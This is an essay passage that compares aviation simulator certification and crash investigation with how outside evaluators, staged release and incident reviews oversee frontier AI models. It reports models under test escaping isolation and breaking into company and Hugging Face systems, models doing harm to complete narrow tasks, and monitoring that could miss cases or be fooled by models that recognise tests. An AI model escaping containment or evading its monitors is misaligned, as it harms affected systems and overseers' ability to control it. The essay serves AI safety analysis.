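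### An approver independent of the maker

Simulator evaluation in aviation is only partly independent. Manufacturers supply most of the reference data, sponsors run the tests, and with the 737 MAX the FAA accepted a design that depended on Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots. The FAA can still inspect a simulator, fly it and refuse to approve it. Outside evaluators of AI systems have begun to gain access to evidence, but they have no power to refuse approval.

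#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The clearest example is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training having worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

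That is weak support for the next release, because better models will remove the reason for confidence. The terms of the review were weak too. METR worked entirely from Anthropic's own report, as if the FAA had read a simulator's qualification test guide without visiting the simulator. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions when Anthropic checked the review before publication.

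METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on other occasions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the company's February 2026 claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not have to act on either finding.

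#### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff would receive "employee-like access", and evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and limited redactions to categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

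Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and aircraft manufacturers also guard their data. But passengers who never see a simulator's data package can rely on an authority that has seen it and could have refused to approve the simulator.

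Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too small, was "not meaningfully independent" and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. He cited METR's own disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. The ties are a reason for caution, although METR's published criticism suggests they have not silenced it. The lack of authority is a more serious objection, and better access does not resolve it.

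OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with assessors from four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before its staff have any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

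OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before publication. The FAA also lets a simulator's sponsor respond to a finding, but it can then withdraw the simulator's approval.

#### Proposals for a public authority

Only a government could supply the missing power. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

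People who support testing AI systems may still disagree about who can stop a release. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticised Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Calvin thought the draft set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record.

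Aviation's arrangements also took decades to develop, so the present weakness of AI oversight does not prove that the condition cannot be met. AISI, a government body with no stake in model sales, already tests models. But an airline could not use a simulator for training credit while the FAA was still learning how to assess it, whereas AI companies can release models while oversight is still developing.

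### Supervised operation after the simulator

A new airline pilot flies 25 hours beside a check pilot who can take the controls. AI developers have a rough equivalent in staged release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outside users. OpenAI requires a review before a model enters each new stage, and has begun to use safety cases.

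In the research stage, OpenAI's models now train without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Flight simulators don't need such precautions because a pilot who crashes one hurts nobody. AI models under test in 2026, however, broke into real computer systems, so OpenAI has to contain the test before it can use the result to decide on release.

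Thirty-five seconds is also a long time by a check pilot's standards. On Flight 587, the tail fin broke off 6.5 seconds after the first officer began moving the rudder. An AI agent can delete files or send a message before anyone tells it to stop. Some of Anthropic's safeguards can block an action, but other monitoring examines records afterwards, which is closer to an airline's analysis of flight data than to a training captain ready to take the controls. Based on examples withheld from the public version of the risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

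Staff are also unusual users. They know the product, mostly mean well and do a lot of programming, so they could use a model for months without exposing it to a teenager in distress or a determined fraudster.

Staged release nevertheless produces far more evidence than supervised flying. A popular chatbot can have a million conversations in a day, even if the developer offers the new model to only a small share of users. If monitoring finds no sign of a particular failure in them, the developer can widen access in steps and withdraw the model if the failure appears later. For common failures, this may be better supervision than any pilot receives.

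Evidence from real-world use is much less helpful for failures that are rare and irreversible. Aviation has the same gap and relies on simulators to fill it. An AI developer would have to fill it with tests that the model may recognise as tests.

### Accident reports that correct the simulator

The crashes near Buffalo and in Indonesia and Ethiopia led to changes in simulators because investigators could compare a recorded flight with what crews had practised or manufacturers had assumed. AI developers often have better records, since they can keep every word a model wrote and every command it ran. Unlike crash investigators studying a pilot, they can also restart the same model from a point just before its mistake, as AISI did after its July incident.

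Developers still have to find the incidents among a very large number of records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access after searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests. The search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four cases and no others as severe.

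METR's request led to the discovery before its reviewers had read anything, which is a good argument for routine outside review. The final search is less reassuring than its size suggests, because a Claude model judged the behaviour of other Claude models and could have missed the same kind of case repeatedly.

At OpenAI, models being tested with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic responded within weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger security for research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes at that company. The FAA, by contrast, took almost two decades to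 set the standards for stall simulation that the NTSB had requested.

Changing tests quickly helps only if the changes address the right problem. Anthropic attributed its own incidents and AISI's partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and said it had described both in earlier safety reports. The companies had been warned, as American Airlines was when Boeing, Airbus and the FAA objected to its rudder training, but the behaviour still reached real systems. Cutting off internet access makes the next test safer, but doesn't make it better at predicting what the model will do when users restore that access.

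AISI came closer to correcting the simulation itself when it turned its incident into 100 new exercises and tested eight models on them. AI still lacks an investigator like the NTSB, which can examine an incident at any company, publish its findings and recommend changes for all companies. The developer usually decides whether an event counts as an incident, and other companies may never learn enough about it to add it to their own tests.
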